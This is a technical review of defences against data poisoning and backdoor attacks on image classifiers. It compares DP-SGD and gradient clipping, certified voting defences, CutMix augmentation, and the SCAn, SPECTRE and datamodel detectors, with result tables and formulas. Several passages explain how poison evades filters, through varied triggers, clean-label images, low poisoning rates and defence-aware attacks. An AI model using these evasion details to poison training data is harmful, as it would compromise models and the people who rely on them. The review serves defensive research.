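| 0.5% | Ordinary | 47.9% | 98.9% | 73.0 |
| | Clipping only | 0.2% | 97.7% | 91.2 |
| | Clipping, noise 0.1 | 0.3% | 97.6% | 92.2 |
| 1% | Ordinary | 97.1% | 99.0% | 27.0 |
| | Clipping only | 0.4% | 97.8% | 92.1 |
| | Clipping, noise 0.1 | 0.3% | 97.7% | 94.9 |
| 5% | Ordinary | 98.1% | 99.1% | 14.9 |
| | Clipping only | 0.3% | 97.5% | 95.3 |
| | Clipping, noise 0.1 | 0.4% | 97.3% | 95.3 |

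The backdoor failed in every network trained with clipping. Clean accuracy fell by less than two percentage points, but the task is so easy that this drop at least doubled the number of errors. Clipping provided nearly all of the protection. A network trained without noise has no differential privacy, so privacy cannot explain why the defence succeeded.

In the ordinary networks, detection got worse as the backdoor got stronger, because a network that has learned the trigger has a low loss on poisoned images. Ranking by loss therefore requires a network that has not learned the backdoor, whereas the spectral signatures method requires one that has.

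The method is slow because DP-SGD has to handle each sample's gradient separately. Du and colleagues found that an epoch could take up to 80 times as long as in ordinary training. Discarding every sample with a high loss could also remove unusual but genuine data along with the poison. Du and colleagues cite earlier research in which differentially private training reduced accuracy most for underrepresented groups, and they point out that their method exploits the same effect.

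### Gradient shaping

Clipping should help most if poisoned gradients are longer than clean ones. Hong, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2020), in *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping*, compared the two on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing. They took a network already trained on clean data, added copies of 1% of the training images with a white square and the label "coat", and trained for another 20 epochs on the enlarged set. Early on, the poisoned gradients were much longer than the clean ones and pointed in a different direction. The differences shrank as the network learned the trigger.

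Starting from a network that had already learned the clean images favours this result, because their gradients were small while the trigger was still new. A network trained from scratch on poisoned data has learned neither the clean images nor the trigger at first.

Hong and colleagues use the term "gradient shaping" for any defence that limits the length of poisoned gradients and brings their direction closer to that of clean ones. Their example is DP-SGD. They used a trigger in only one experiment. Their main tests used attacks that lower a model's overall accuracy or make it misclassify one particular image, so those tests are only indirect evidence about backdoors.

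DP-SGD did well against an attack that slightly distorts one correctly labelled training sample so that the model misclassifies a chosen test sample.

| Data and model | Attack success, ordinary training | Attack success, clipping only | Relative loss of accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase-100 (shopping records), logistic regression | 46.6% | 9.3% | under 10% |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional network | 50.0% | 21.0% | 48% |

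On CIFAR-10, a setting with noise gave about the same protection but reduced accuracy by 15%. For a small network on Fashion-MNIST, clipping lowered the attack's success rate to 1.3% and reduced accuracy by 4%.

An attacker with several poisoned samples could get around the clipping. On Purchase-100, the attack still succeeded more than 94% of the time, but needed 5.4 poisoned samples on average instead of 1.1. Adding enough noise reduced the attack's success rate to 7%, but the model lost three quarters of its accuracy. Hong and colleagues explain that several poisoned samples can land in one batch, where their clipped gradients add up. A backdoor attacker with hundreds of poisoned samples has the same advantage.

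Hong and colleagues also tested two attacks on overall accuracy, using a logistic regression model trained to tell dresses from coats. With poison equal to 40% of the clean data, random wrong labels reduced accuracy by 2.8%, and clipping cut this to 1.1%. An attack developed by Steinhardt and colleagues reduced accuracy by 17.8% under ordinary training and 21.7% with tight clipping, and adding noise did not help. Its 4,320 poisoned samples were copies of just three images, 3,970 of them of the same coat. Hong and colleagues consider such poison unrealistic, and a search for duplicates would find it. But the result shows that clipping cannot prevent harm from a large number of samples that all pull the model in exactly the same direction.

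### What differential privacy guarantees

With enough noise, DP-SGD comes with a mathematical guarantee. Let $\mathcal{M}$ be a training algorithm that involves chance, and let $D$ and $D'$ be two training sets that differ in one sample. The algorithm is $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-differentially private if, for every set $S$ of possible results,

$$P[\mathcal{M}(D) \in S] \ \le\ e^{\varepsilon}\, P[\mathcal{M}(D') \in S] + \delta$$

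A small $\varepsilon$ means that one sample can hardly change the probability of any outcome, and $\delta$ is a small allowance for failure. Applying the inequality $k$ times, changing one sample each time, gives a guarantee, known as group privacy, for $k$ changed samples. The factor becomes $e^{k\varepsilon}$, and the allowance also grows.

The result of training can be any property of the finished model, including the label it gives a triggered image. Suppose models trained on clean data give the attacker's label to 1% of triggered images. If $\delta$ is zero, $k$ poisoned samples can raise the expected attack success rate to at most $e^{k\varepsilon} \times 1\%$.

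| Poisoned samples | $\varepsilon=0.01$ | $\varepsilon=0.1$ | $\varepsilon=2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 1.1% | 7.4% |
| 10 | 1.1% | 2.7% | no limit |
| 50 | 1.6% | no limit | no limit |
| 250 | 12.2% | no limit | no limit |

"No limit" means that the bound exceeds 100%, so it rules nothing out. At $\varepsilon=2$, the bound passes 100% with the third poisoned sample. For the 250 images in the smaller CIFAR-10 attacks by Tran and colleagues, $\varepsilon$ would have to be below about 0.018 to keep the bound under 100%, which would require a great deal of noise.

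Ma, Zhu and Hsu proved a bound of the same kind in 2019. If $J$ is the attacker's expected cost, which is never negative and is low when the attack succeeds, then $k$ changes cannot reduce it below $e^{-k\varepsilon}J$. Razmi, Lou and Xiong (2023) describe this bound as loose in *Does Differential Privacy Prevent Backdoor Attacks in Practice?*

Du and colleagues' theorem has the same weakness. They scale the loss to lie between 0 and 1, and define an outlier as a sample on which the best possible model has a loss at least $T$ above average. If the training set contains $n$ normal samples and $c$ outliers, then with probability at least $1-\gamma$ the expected gap in loss between an outlier and normal data is at least

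$$T - 2\left(\xi + \sqrt{\frac{n(e^{\varepsilon}-1+\delta)^2}{2}\log\frac{2}{\gamma}} + e^{c\varepsilon} - 1 + c\,e^{c\varepsilon}\delta\right)$$

Here $\xi$ is the error introduced by the noise and the limited amount of data. More noise increases $\xi$ but reduces the other terms, which fits the finding that too much noise hurts detection. More outliers require a smaller $\varepsilon$. Because $T$ cannot exceed 1, the bound can easily be negative. With 60,000 samples and 95% confidence, $\varepsilon$ would have to be below about 0.0015 for the bound to be positive. The theorem therefore cannot explain why clipping without noise stopped the backdoors in the experiments.

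### Certified defences

Other researchers have looked for certificates, which are proofs that an attacker who changed up to a certain number of training samples could not have altered the model's answer to a particular input.

Levine and Feizi's Deep Partition Aggregation, published in 2021, does this by voting. The defender splits the training set into $N$ parts by a fixed rule, trains a separate model on each part, and takes the most common answer. Adding or removing a training sample affects only one part, and so at most one vote. If the winning class has $n_1$ votes and the runner-up $n_2$, then $k$ changes can close the gap between them by at most $2k$. The answer is safe as long as

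$$n_1 - n_2 > 2k$$

A vote of 70 to 20 is safe against 24 changes. With 100 parts, even a unanimous vote is safe against at most 49 changes, or 0.1% of the CIFAR-10 training set. To cover 250 changes, the defender would need at least 501 parts, each with about 100 of the 50,000 images. Models trained on so few images make more mistakes and disagree more often, which narrows the vote margins the certificate depends on.

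In the original form of randomised smoothing, the defender classifies many noisy copies of a test image and takes the majority answer. A small change to the image barely alters the distribution of noisy copies, so it cannot overturn a clear majority. Researchers have extended the idea to training by adding noise to the training data or using a noisy training algorithm such as DP-SGD, then taking the majority answer from many trained models.

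A certificate against changes to the training data covers only part of the backdoor problem. For a stop sign with a sticker, it shows that the model's prediction is the same as it would have been after clean training, but not that it matches the prediction for the sign without the sticker. A joint certificate shows this too, but only for triggers that change the image by less than a certain distance.

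*Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) presents a general way to calculate joint certificates. Most earlier ones applied only to simple training procedures or particular kinds of model. The new method describes each source of randomness by its privacy profile, the smallest $\delta$ for every value of $\varepsilon$, which gives much more information than a single pair $(\varepsilon,\delta)$. Existing software can combine the profiles of different steps, such as DP-SGD during training and Gaussian noise on the test image. To cover $R$ changed samples, the method calculates the effect of all $R$ changes together, considering every split into additions and removals, instead of multiplying by $e^{\varepsilon}$ for each sample.

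The certificates still cover only a small number of poisoned samples. One CIFAR-10 experiment in *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks* uses DP-SGD training for eight epochs with $\sigma=3$ and batches of 128. The paper approximates the whole process as ordinary Gaussian noise. Under that approximation, if 99% of the trained models agree on an answer, the certificate covers roughly 50 changed images, again about 0.1% of the training set.

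Allowing for a trigger further reduces the number of changed training samples the certificate covers. In a two-class problem with 100 parts in which 95% of the votes agree, it covers 44 if the test image stays the same, and 27 if the attacker can also shift the test image by one standard deviation of the noise. The triggers it allows for may be very faint. One of the MNIST experiments covers changes to the test image of up to 0.2 in Euclidean distance, whereas turning a single black pixel white is a change of 1 if pixel values run from 0 to 1.

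These certificates also hold only if a long proof is correct. The 2026 paper identifies an error in an earlier certificate for DP-SGD by Liu and colleagues (2023). Their proof assumed that $r$ changed samples could shift the sum of gradients no further than one sample could, when they can shift it $r$ times as far. Correcting this divides the effective noise by $r$, so the original certificates overstated the guaranteed robustness. In the new experiments, both DP-SGD and partitioning start from a network pretrained on ImageNet, a large public image collection, and the certificates cover only the data used after pretraining.

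Voting can stop attacks far larger than those it is certified to stop. Razmi and colleagues tested PATE, another method designed for privacy, on CIFAR-10. They trained 200 "teacher" models on separate parts of 40,000 images and used the teachers' votes to label another 10,000. They then left out any image on which too few teachers agreed and trained the final model on the rest. When 10% of one class was poisoned and relabelled as the target class, the attack success rate was at most 1%. Clean accuracy was 85.0%, compared with 91.2% for the undefended model. The defence worked best without the noise that PATE needs for privacy, which suggests that the protection came from the separate training sets and the threshold for agreement.

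### The cost in practice

In *Training with More Confidence*, Wang, Zhai and colleagues (2022) included DP-SGD in a comparison with their own method, NONE. The table shows their results for ResNet18, a small ResNet. GTSRB is a set of German traffic sign images, and ImageNet-10 is a ten-class subset of ImageNet.

| Data set and attack | Clean accuracy, ordinary / DP-SGD | Attack success rate, ordinary / DP-SGD |
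|---|---|---|
| MNIST, one target class | 99.6% / 97.3% | 99.98% / 0.13% |
| CIFAR-10, one target class | 94.1% / 52.29% | 100% / 99.99% |
| GTSRB, one target class | 96.7% / 55.7% | 99.8% / 90.9% |
| ImageNet-10, one target class | 89.8% / 40.3% | 99.1% / 29.6% |
| CIFAR-10, target depends on true class | 94.4% / 52.2% | 92.0% / 12.2% |
| CIFAR-10, clean-label | 94.7% / 54.0% | 83.4% / 11.0% |

The MNIST result agrees with Du and colleagues'. On CIFAR-10, clipping and noise reduced accuracy so much that the model misclassified nearly half of the ordinary images, but the trigger still worked almost every time.

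The batch example suggests why. To recognise cats and trucks, a network has to learn many different features, each from a fraction of the images. A fixed trigger is one simple feature that looks the same in every poisoned image. Suppose five samples in a batch of 100 contain the trigger and their gradients point in the same direction. After each gradient is clipped to norm 1, the sum of these five has norm 5, while the sum of the 95 clean gradients has norm of about 10 if they are mostly unrelated. Razmi and colleagues saw something similar in one of their settings, with heavy noise, tight clipping and a low learning rate. They speculate that the model could hardly learn what normal images look like, but retained the "repetitive and striking patterns" of the triggers.

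DP-SGD reduced the attack success rate in the last two rows of the table, but partly because the model had low clean accuracy. In the attack where the target depends on the true class, the model has to recognise the object before it can give the attacker's label, and a model with 52% clean accuracy often cannot do so.

Razmi and colleagues reached a much more favourable conclusion about DP-SGD. With 10% of one class poisoned, or about 1% of the whole CIFAR-10 training set, it kept the attack success rate at or below 1%, with 88.7% clean accuracy. At the $\varepsilon$ of 2 used, the formal guarantee is meaningless after two poisoned samples, and the training set contained about 500. Methods that add noise only to the labels gave mixed results in the same test. ALIBI reached 89.5% clean accuracy in less than half the training time, but LP-2ST reached only 79.9%.

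Two differences in training probably account for much of the gap. Wang and colleagues used the default settings from Hong and colleagues' code, whereas Razmi and colleagues started from a network pretrained on ImageNet and trained only its final layers on the poisoned data. That network could already recognise objects, so the noise had less to damage, and the poison could not change the earlier layers, which were not trained.

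Razmi and colleagues also used the attack success rate to choose their settings, looking for the largest $\varepsilon$ that kept it below 1% for each method. A real defender could not do this, having no triggered images. In their tests, changing the optimiser, the learning rate or the clipping norm could change the attack success rate considerably, and tighter clipping did not always weaken the backdoor. They think differences in such settings explain why earlier studies of DP-SGD disagreed. In 2021 Jagielski and Oprea had already argued that differential privacy is not itself a defence against poisoning, and that DP-SGD's robustness might come from settings other than the noise.

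### Data augmentation

A cheaper way to weaken a trigger is to disturb the images. Trainers routinely flip and crop training images at random so that the model sees more variety, a practice called data augmentation. Borgnia, Cherepanova and colleagues (2020), in *Strong Data Augmentation Sanitizes Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks Without an Accuracy Tradeoff*, tested more drastic versions. Mixup blends two images and their labels, and cutout blanks out a random patch. CutMix pastes a random rectangle from one image onto another and mixes the labels in proportion to area:

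$$\tilde{x} = M \odot x_i + (1-M) \odot x_j, \qquad \tilde{y} = \lambda y_i + (1-\lambda) y_j$$

The mask $M$ is 1 where the first image shows and 0 inside the rectangle, $\odot$ is pixel-by-pixel multiplication, and $\lambda$ is the share of the first image that remains. A rectangle may cover the trigger or cut it in two. It may also carry the trigger into an image from another class, where the trigger predicts the target label less reliably.

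To test backdoor attacks, Borgnia and colleagues put a 4-by-4-pixel patch on CIFAR-10 images that already belonged to the target class. They poisoned either all of that class (10% of the training set) or a tenth of it (1% of the training set), and averaged the results over four runs.

| | Baseline | Mixup | CutMix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate, whole class poisoned | 100% | 100% | 36% |
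| Attack success rate, 10% of class poisoned | 57% | 42% | 23% |
| Clean accuracy, whole class poisoned | 85% | 85% | 94% |
| Clean accuracy, 10% of class poisoned | 94% | 95% | 95% |

CutMix raised clean accuracy from 85% to 94% when the whole class was poisoned. Without it, the network apparently learned to recognise that class by the patch alone, and so failed on clean test images, which have no patch. Mixup was less effective because blending two images leaves the whole patch visible, though fainter. CutMix is far easier to use than DP-SGD and did not reduce accuracy here, but it did not remove the backdoor. The attack still worked on 23% of attempts, which is useful to an attacker who can try several times.

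Protection against one kind of poisoning did not carry over to another. Borgnia and colleagues also tested Witches' Brew, an attack that needs no trigger and distorts training images almost invisibly so that the model misclassifies one chosen image. CutMix reduced the attack's success rate only from 90% to 75%. DP-SGD with enough noise reduced it to 1% but lowered clean accuracy from 92% to 82%. MaxUp, which makes four cutout versions of each image and trains on the one with the highest loss, reduced the attack's success rate to 5%, with accuracy at 86%.

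They then let the attacker prepare the poison with the defence in mind. The attack now succeeded 40% of the time against DP-SGD and 20% against MaxUp. They did not test backdoors this way. An attacker who expected CutMix might repeat the trigger across the whole image, so that any piece CutMix kept would contain it.

Several of the same researchers combined data augmentation with differential privacy in *DP-InstaHide* (2021). According to *Dataset Security for Machine Learning*, this line of work proved that augmentations which defend well against poisoning can also strengthen the privacy guarantee. Razmi and colleagues switched augmentation off in their 2023 experiments because earlier studies had found that it weakened the attacks, which would have biased their results. Attack success rates measured without augmentation may therefore overstate the danger to a trainer who routinely uses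 it.

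## When poisoned samples do not stand out, 2019 to 2023

Spectral signatures and activation clustering, the 2018 filters, fail when a network's representations do not clearly separate poisoned samples from clean ones. Between 2019 and 2021, researchers designed filters that can detect smaller differences between the two. Khaddaj, Leclerc, Mądry (who had helped to invent spectral signatures) and colleagues argued in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) that no filter can recognise a backdoor without some assumption about the data or the attack.

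### Why the 2018 filters miss poison

Spectral signatures uses only the direction in which a class varies most, so the separation lemma requires a wider gap when poison is rare or the class is varied. In *SPECTRE*, Hayase, Kong and colleagues (2021) tested the filter on smaller attacks. They added a coloured pixel to CIFAR-10 pictures of trucks, labelled the pictures as deer and mixed them with the 5,000 real deer. In some runs they used two or three different pixels, each on a different part of the poisoned set, and applied them all together at test time.

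| Different triggers | Poisoned images | Poisoned images removed by spectral signatures | Attack success rate, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 471 | 94.2%, 0.4% |
| 1 | 250 | 103 | 89.0%, 88.0% |
| 1 | 125 | 0 | 62.7%, 83.4% |
| 2 | 500 | 172 | 98.7%, 91.4% |
| 3 | 500 | 147 | 99.0%, 97.0% |

In the run with 125 poisoned images, the filter removed about 187 images, all of them clean. The attack then worked better than before, which Hayase and colleagues attribute to the loss of clean data. Activation clustering did no better, even though the researchers specified which cluster contained more poison. With a single trigger, it left the attack success rate at 82% or higher.

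Varying the trigger weakens the filter because each trigger shifts its own share of the poisoned samples in a different direction, so no single direction captures all of the poison. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, a survey by Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), describes the same pattern across many classical data-cleaning methods, which work against a patch that the attacker reuses but struggle with triggers that differ from one image to the next.

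Clean-label attacks can be even harder to detect. In *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks*, Saha, Subramanya and Pirsiavash (2020) tested the spectral signatures filter on poisoned images that had correct labels and no visible trigger, because the attacker reveals the trigger only at test time. For each of ten pairs of ImageNet classes, they added 100 poisoned images to 800 clean ones in the target class and specified the target class for the filter. The filter flagged the 15% of images with the highest scores, or 135 images.

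In eight of the ten pairs, none of the 135 images the filter picked was poisoned. In the other two, the filter found 55 and 8 of the 100 poisoned images. A random selection of 135 images would have included about 15 poisoned ones, so the filter did worse than chance in nine of the ten pairs. The poisoned images apparently lay closer to the middle of the class than ordinary images did, at least along the direction the filter examined.

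This test put spectral signatures at a disadvantage in one respect. Saha and colleagues' main experiments trained only the last layer of a pretrained network, so training could not amplify the trigger's signal in the representations. But many trainers reuse pretrained networks this way, and the attack worked on them. In a two-class task, accuracy on triggered images from the source class fell from 98.7% to 43.7%.

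Poisoned images can sometimes be detected even when their labels are correct. Hayase and colleagues also tested clean-label attacks that distort the images and add a visible pattern to their corners. In one version, the spectral signatures defence found all 250 poisoned images, but only one when there were 125. The attack still succeeded 84% of the time with 125 poisoned images.

How much poisoned samples stand out also depends on the classes and the network. Hayase and colleagues repeated the single-pixel attack with nine other pairs of classes and 500 poisoned images, and the filter removed from 195 to 491 of them. *Towards A Proactive ML Approach for Detecting Backdoor Poison Samples* reports that one attack left a much clearer gap in a standard ResNet18 than in a version of ResNet20 with about a fortieth as many weights.

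### Removing natural variation

In many of these failures the poison does shift the representations, but in a direction where clean images vary little. The filter looks elsewhere because clean images vary more in other directions. Whitening corrects for this by rescaling the representations so that clean samples vary equally in every direction. If $\hat\mu$ and $\hat\Sigma$ are estimates of the clean samples' average and covariance matrix, the whitened form of a representation $h$ is

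$$\tilde h = \hat\Sigma^{-1/2}(h-\hat\mu)$$

Suppose each representation has only two numbers, and 5% of a class is poisoned. The first number reflects something like the background of the photograph and has a variance of 100 in both clean and poisoned samples. The second has a variance of 1 within each group, but the trigger adds 6 to it.

Over the whole class, the second number has a variance of $1 + 0.05\times0.95\times6^2 = 2.71$, far below the first number's 100. The top singular vector therefore points along the first number, which has nothing to do with the trigger. Whitening divides the first number by 10, the square root of 100, and leaves the second unchanged. The variances are now 1 and 2.71, so the top singular vector points along the second number. The table shows one sample from each group, with positions measured from the clean average.

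| | Clean sample | Poisoned sample |
|---|---|---|
| Original representation | (12, 0.5) | (3, 6) |
| Squared distance along the top singular vector | 144 | 9 |
| Whitened representation | (1.2, 0.5) | (0.3, 6) |
| Squared distance along the new top singular vector | 0.25 | 36 |

Before whitening, the clean sample looks more suspicious. Afterwards the poisoned one does, by a wide margin.

The defender needs the covariance of the clean samples, but the class also contains poison. Using the covariance of the whole class would divide the second number by $\sqrt{2.71}$, about 1.65. Both variances would then be exactly 1, and no direction would stand out. *Towards a Defense Against Federated Backdoor Attacks Under Continuous Training* (2022) gives a mathematical construction in which this kind of filtering removes no more than a proportionate share of the poison if the data is not whitened, or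 is whitened using a covariance estimate that the poison has distorted.

SCAn and SPECTRE, the two main statistical defences designed to address the weaknesses of the 2018 filters, differ in how they estimate the covariance. SCAn uses a clean reference set, while SPECTRE uses the poisoned class itself, with a method that limits the effect of outliers.

### SCAn: one group or two

Tang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Demon in the Variant*, introduced SCAn, short for Statistical Contamination Analyzer. It treats the representation of an image in class $t$ as the sum of two parts:

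$$r = \mu_t + e$$

The identity $\mu_t$ is the same for every image in the class, while the variation $e$ differs from image to image. In face recognition, the identity is the person, and the variation includes pose, lighting and expression. Tang and colleagues assume that the variation follows the same distribution in every clean class, since anyone can smile or turn their head. The defender can then learn the normal variation from all classes together and use it to check whether a class contains poison.

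1. Train a network on the untrusted data and record the representations of the training set and of a clean reference set.
2. Use the clean reference set to estimate $S_e$, the covariance matrix of the variation. The method is expectation-maximisation, which alternates between estimating each image's identity and variation and updating the covariances.
3. For each class in the training set, fit a single group with centre $\mu_t$ and covariance $S_e$.
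4. Fit two groups to the same class, with centres $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ and the same covariance. Start by assigning samples to the groups at random, estimate the centres, move each sample to the group that fits it better, and repeat until the assignments settle.
5. Measure how much better two groups fit than one.

The measure in the last step is a likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the data are under each description. For class $t$ it works out as

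$$J_t = \sum_{r}\left[(r-\mu_t)^\top S_e^{-1}(r-\mu_t) - (r-\mu_{j(r)})^\top S_e^{-1}(r-\mu_{j(r)})\right]$$

where $j(r)$ is the group, 1 or 2, to which the algorithm assigned $r$. Each term is a squared distance to a centre after whitening with $S_e$. A large $J_t$ means that the samples lie much closer to two separate centres than to one shared centre.

Two centres nearly always fit better than one, even for a clean class, so SCAn compares each class with the rest:

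$$J_t^* = \frac{|J_t - \text{median}(J)|}{1.4826 \times \text{median}(|J-\text{median}(J)|)}$$

The denominator measures how much $J$ typically varies between classes, and a few extreme classes hardly affect it. SCAn reports a class as poisoned if $J_t^*$ exceeds $e^2 \approx 7.39$.

Tang and colleagues tested SCAn on ordinary backdoors and on an attack of their own, in which the trigger works only on images from certain classes. They set each method's threshold to catch 99% of poisoned classes and counted false alarms. Against ordinary backdoors, neither SCAn nor activation clustering raised any false alarms on GTSRB or CIFAR-10. Against the new attack, activation clustering wrongly flagged 90.6% of the clean cases on GTSRB and 47.8% on CIFAR-10, while SCAn wrongly flagged 0.15% and 0%.

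SCAn needs a clean reference set. The comparison used 1,000 clean images, and other experiments used 10% of the data set. In one test, a clean set equal to 0.3% of the data was enough. SCAn still worked when 17% of the reference images in each class were poisoned.

Comparing classes works less well when an attacker targets many of them at once. With a clean set equal to 1% of the data, SCAn began to miss poisoned classes when the attacker used eight or more triggers, each with its own target. With a clean set equal to 18%, it could handle attacks on 21 of the 43 GTSRB classes. Once more than half of the classes are poisoned, the median describes a poisoned class. Tang and colleagues note that such a broad attack is easier to notice in other ways. On ImageNet, for example, it lowered the model's accuracy from 76.3% to 71.1%.

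The formula also fails when there are only two classes. Both are equally far from the median, so each always scores 0.67, however much poison one of them contains. In their one two-class experiment, on dogs and fish, Tang and colleagues compared the raw values of $J$ instead.

SCAn's assumption that all classes vary in the same way suits faces and traffic signs better than classes of very different kinds. In a face dataset, Tang and colleagues noticed that people with both baby and adult photographs scored higher than other clean classes, though still well below the poisoned ones. They tested SCAn only on images.

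### SPECTRE: whitening without clean data

Hayase and colleagues designed SPECTRE for a defender who has no clean reference set. Like the 2018 filters, it first trains a network on the poisoned data and records the representations. It then applies four steps to the suspected class.

1. Reduce each representation to $k$ numbers, its positions along the $k$ directions in which the class varies most.
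2. Estimate the average and covariance of the clean samples with a robust method. This method looks for combinations of directions in which the data are more spread out than a normal distribution allows, discards the most extreme samples, and repeats until the remaining data look normal.
3. Whiten all the samples in the class with these estimates, including those that the previous step discarded.
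4. Give every sample an outlier score and remove the $1.5m$ samples with the highest scores, where $m$ is the estimated number of poisoned samples.

The first step is necessary because robust estimation needs many samples. The number required for its guarantee grows with the square of the number of dimensions. The network's representations have 4,096 dimensions, but a CIFAR-10 class has only 5,000 clean images. The guarantee also assumes that the clean samples follow a normal distribution.

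No single value of $k$ works for every attack. If $k$ is too small, the reduced data may leave out the direction in which the poison differs, but if it is too large, the data include directions in which the clean samples are far from normal, and the robust estimate becomes inaccurate. SPECTRE therefore tries many values. For each one, it removes the suspected poison, whitens the whole class using only the remaining samples, and calculates the average outlier score. It keeps the value that gives the highest average, because correctly identified poison should stand out from the remaining samples. This removed 98.2% of the poison on average across the experiments, and at least 87.1% in every experiment. With $k$ fixed at 20, the average was 76.5%, and in some attacks the filter found no poison.

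The outlier score adapts a method from *Quantum Entropy Scoring for Fast Robust Mean Estimation and Improved Outlier Detection* (2019). That paper points out that outliers may lie in several directions, so a score based on one direction can miss many of them. Let $\tilde\Sigma$ be the average of $\tilde h\tilde h^\top$ over the whitened class, poison included. The score is

$$\tau = \frac{\tilde h^\top Q\,\tilde h}{\text{Tr}(Q)}, \qquad Q = \exp\left(\frac{\alpha(\tilde\Sigma - I)}{\|\tilde\Sigma\|_2 - 1}\right)$$

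Here $\|\tilde\Sigma\|_2$ is the largest variance in any direction and $\text{Tr}(Q)$ is the sum of the diagonal entries of $Q$. With $\alpha=0$, every direction counts equally, so the score depends only on the length of $\tilde h$. As $\alpha$ grows, the score approaches the squared distance along the top singular vector alone. Hayase and colleagues use $\alpha=4$. With this value, the second number in the two-number example counts $e^4$ (about 55) times as much as the first. The clean sample scores about 0.3 and the poisoned one about 35.

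To find the target class, SPECTRE runs this procedure on every class and picks the one with the highest average score. It chose correctly in every attack with a success rate above 33%. Because it removes samples from only one class, it discards far fewer clean images than spectral signatures does.

In the main experiments with trucks labelled as deer, SPECTRE reduced the attack success rate to 0.2% or less in all nine pixel attacks with 125 to 500 poisoned images. It also found every poisoned image in clean-label attacks that used 62, 125 or 250. The next table shows how many poisoned images it removed when Hayase and colleagues left out whitening, or whitened with the ordinary covariance of the poisoned class.

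| Attack | Poisoned images | Removed without whitening | Removed with ordinary whitening | Removed with robust whitening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel | 250 | 131 | 203 | 249 |
| One pixel | 125 | 0 | 51 | 124 |
| Three different pixels | 500 | 153 | 336 | 490 |
| Faint wave pattern | 250 | 2 | 105 | 248 |
| Clean-label, altered by an image generator | 125 | 79 | 124 | 125 |

Ordinary whitening helps in most cases, but the robust estimate makes the difference when there is little poison.

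The results were less consistent for other pairs of classes. When the trigger was a single pixel, SPECTRE still removed at least 118 of 125 poisoned images. When the attack used three different pixels on images of deer labelled as cars, SPECTRE found none of the 125, and the attack still worked 35% of the time after retraining. Hayase and colleagues suspect that in such cases the network merges the clean and poisoned samples at an earlier layer than the one they examined.

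SPECTRE also needs to know roughly how many samples are poisoned, both to compute its robust estimate and to decide how many samples to remove. The experiments used the true number, which a real defender would not know. The procedure for finding the target class always picks one, so SPECTRE would remove samples from a clean data set too.

*Towards A Proactive ML Approach* explains that attackers who design attacks to evade these filters can make the representations of poisoned and clean samples overlap. In the paper's CIFAR-10 tests, SCAn found no poisoned samples in three such attacks, including the one Tang and colleagues built it to resist. SPECTRE found 78% to 100% of the poisoned samples on CIFAR-10 but none on GTSRB. The tests deliberately used low poisoning rates. The paper instead proposes confusion training, which changes how the defender trains the network used for detection.

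### Is it a backdoor or a feature?

Khaddaj and colleagues question the assumption behind all of these filters that poisoned samples are outliers. In robust statistics, guarantees about outliers depend on assumptions about the clean data, such as that they follow a normal distribution. Nobody has a comparable description of natural photographs. Khaddaj and colleagues argue that without one, a trigger is just another feature of the data.

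In one of their examples supporting this, they pasted computer-generated hats onto ImageNet pictures of cats and left the labels unchanged. The trained model then tended to classify other things with hats as cats. The poisoned images were fairly plausible pictures of cats with hats, which a real collection might contain.

Another example involves unaltered training data. ImageNet has a class for tennis balls, and adding a tennis ball to a picture of something else can make an ordinary model classify the picture as a tennis ball. Khaddaj and colleagues also cite earlier work in which antlers made CIFAR-10 models more likely to classify an image as a deer. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) reports that most kinds of injected backdoor have natural counterparts in models trained on clean data.

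Two identical data sets can have different origins. In one, photographers happened to take pictures of cats in hats. In the other, an attacker added the hats. Any algorithm that sees only the data must give the same answer for both, so it either flags the natural pictures as poisoned or misses the attack. To do better, it needs an assumption about what natural data or attacks look like.

Existing defences make assumptions about the data, often without stating them. Spectral signatures and SPECTRE assume that poisoned samples can be separated from clean ones in the model's representations. Certified defences such as Levine and Feizi's assume that a model can do well using only features that appear in more samples than the attacker can alter. Khaddaj and colleagues think this second assumption is unrealistic, because many useful features are rare.

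### The strongest feature

Khaddaj and colleagues propose a different assumption, that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training set. They define strength by what happens when the training set includes one more example of a feature. Let $g_\phi(k)$ be the model's average margin on held-out samples with feature $\phi$, after training on data that contain exactly $k$ other samples with it. The margin is the model's score for the sample's label minus its highest score for any other label. The strength of the feature is

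$$s_\phi(k) = g_\phi(k+1) - g_\phi(k)$$

An extra picture of a rare dog breed may help the model a great deal with that breed, while an extra picture with grass in it changes little. A trigger should be strong in this sense, because in a successful attack a limited number of samples is enough to make a trigger that had no effect control the model's output. Formally, if there are $p$ poisoned samples and the defender trains on random subsets containing a share $\alpha$ of the data, the trigger's strength at $k=\alpha p$ must exceed that of every other feature found in $p$ samples by some margin $\delta$.

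This reasoning shows that the trigger must be strong at some value of $k$, but not that it is strong at $\alpha p$ or stronger than every natural feature. In one experiment with a lot of poison, half of the poisoned samples were enough to teach the model the trigger fully, so adding more had no effect and the measured strength was close to zero. Training on 30% of the data instead of 50% solved the problem, but a defender would not know in advance which share to use.

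The detector estimates how much each training sample affects the model's margin on every other sample. Khaddaj and colleagues train a large number of models on random subsets of the data and fit a linear approximation, called a datamodel. Its weight $w_{z,i}$ is the estimated effect on sample $z$ of including sample $i$ in training. Poisoned samples strongly support one another, since each one teaches the model the trigger that the others contain. The detector therefore looks for the group $G$ of $p$ samples, out of $n$, that maximises

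$$\sum_{z\in G}\left(\frac{1}{p}\sum_{i\in G} w_{z,i} \;-\; \frac{1}{n-p}\sum_{i\notin G} w_{z,i}\right)$$

The first term in brackets is the average effect on $z$ of samples inside the group, and the second is the average effect of samples outside it. Khaddaj and colleagues prove that the best group is exactly the set of poisoned samples if the trigger is sufficiently stronger than any other feature and the linear approximation is accurate enough.

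Finding the best group exactly is too slow, and the defender does not know $p$. The practical version, which the proof does not cover, tries ten group sizes from 10 to 5,120, with 1,000 random starting groups for each. It improves each group by swapping samples in and out until no swap helps. Samples that appear often in the final groups receive a high score, and the defender removes the top 10%.

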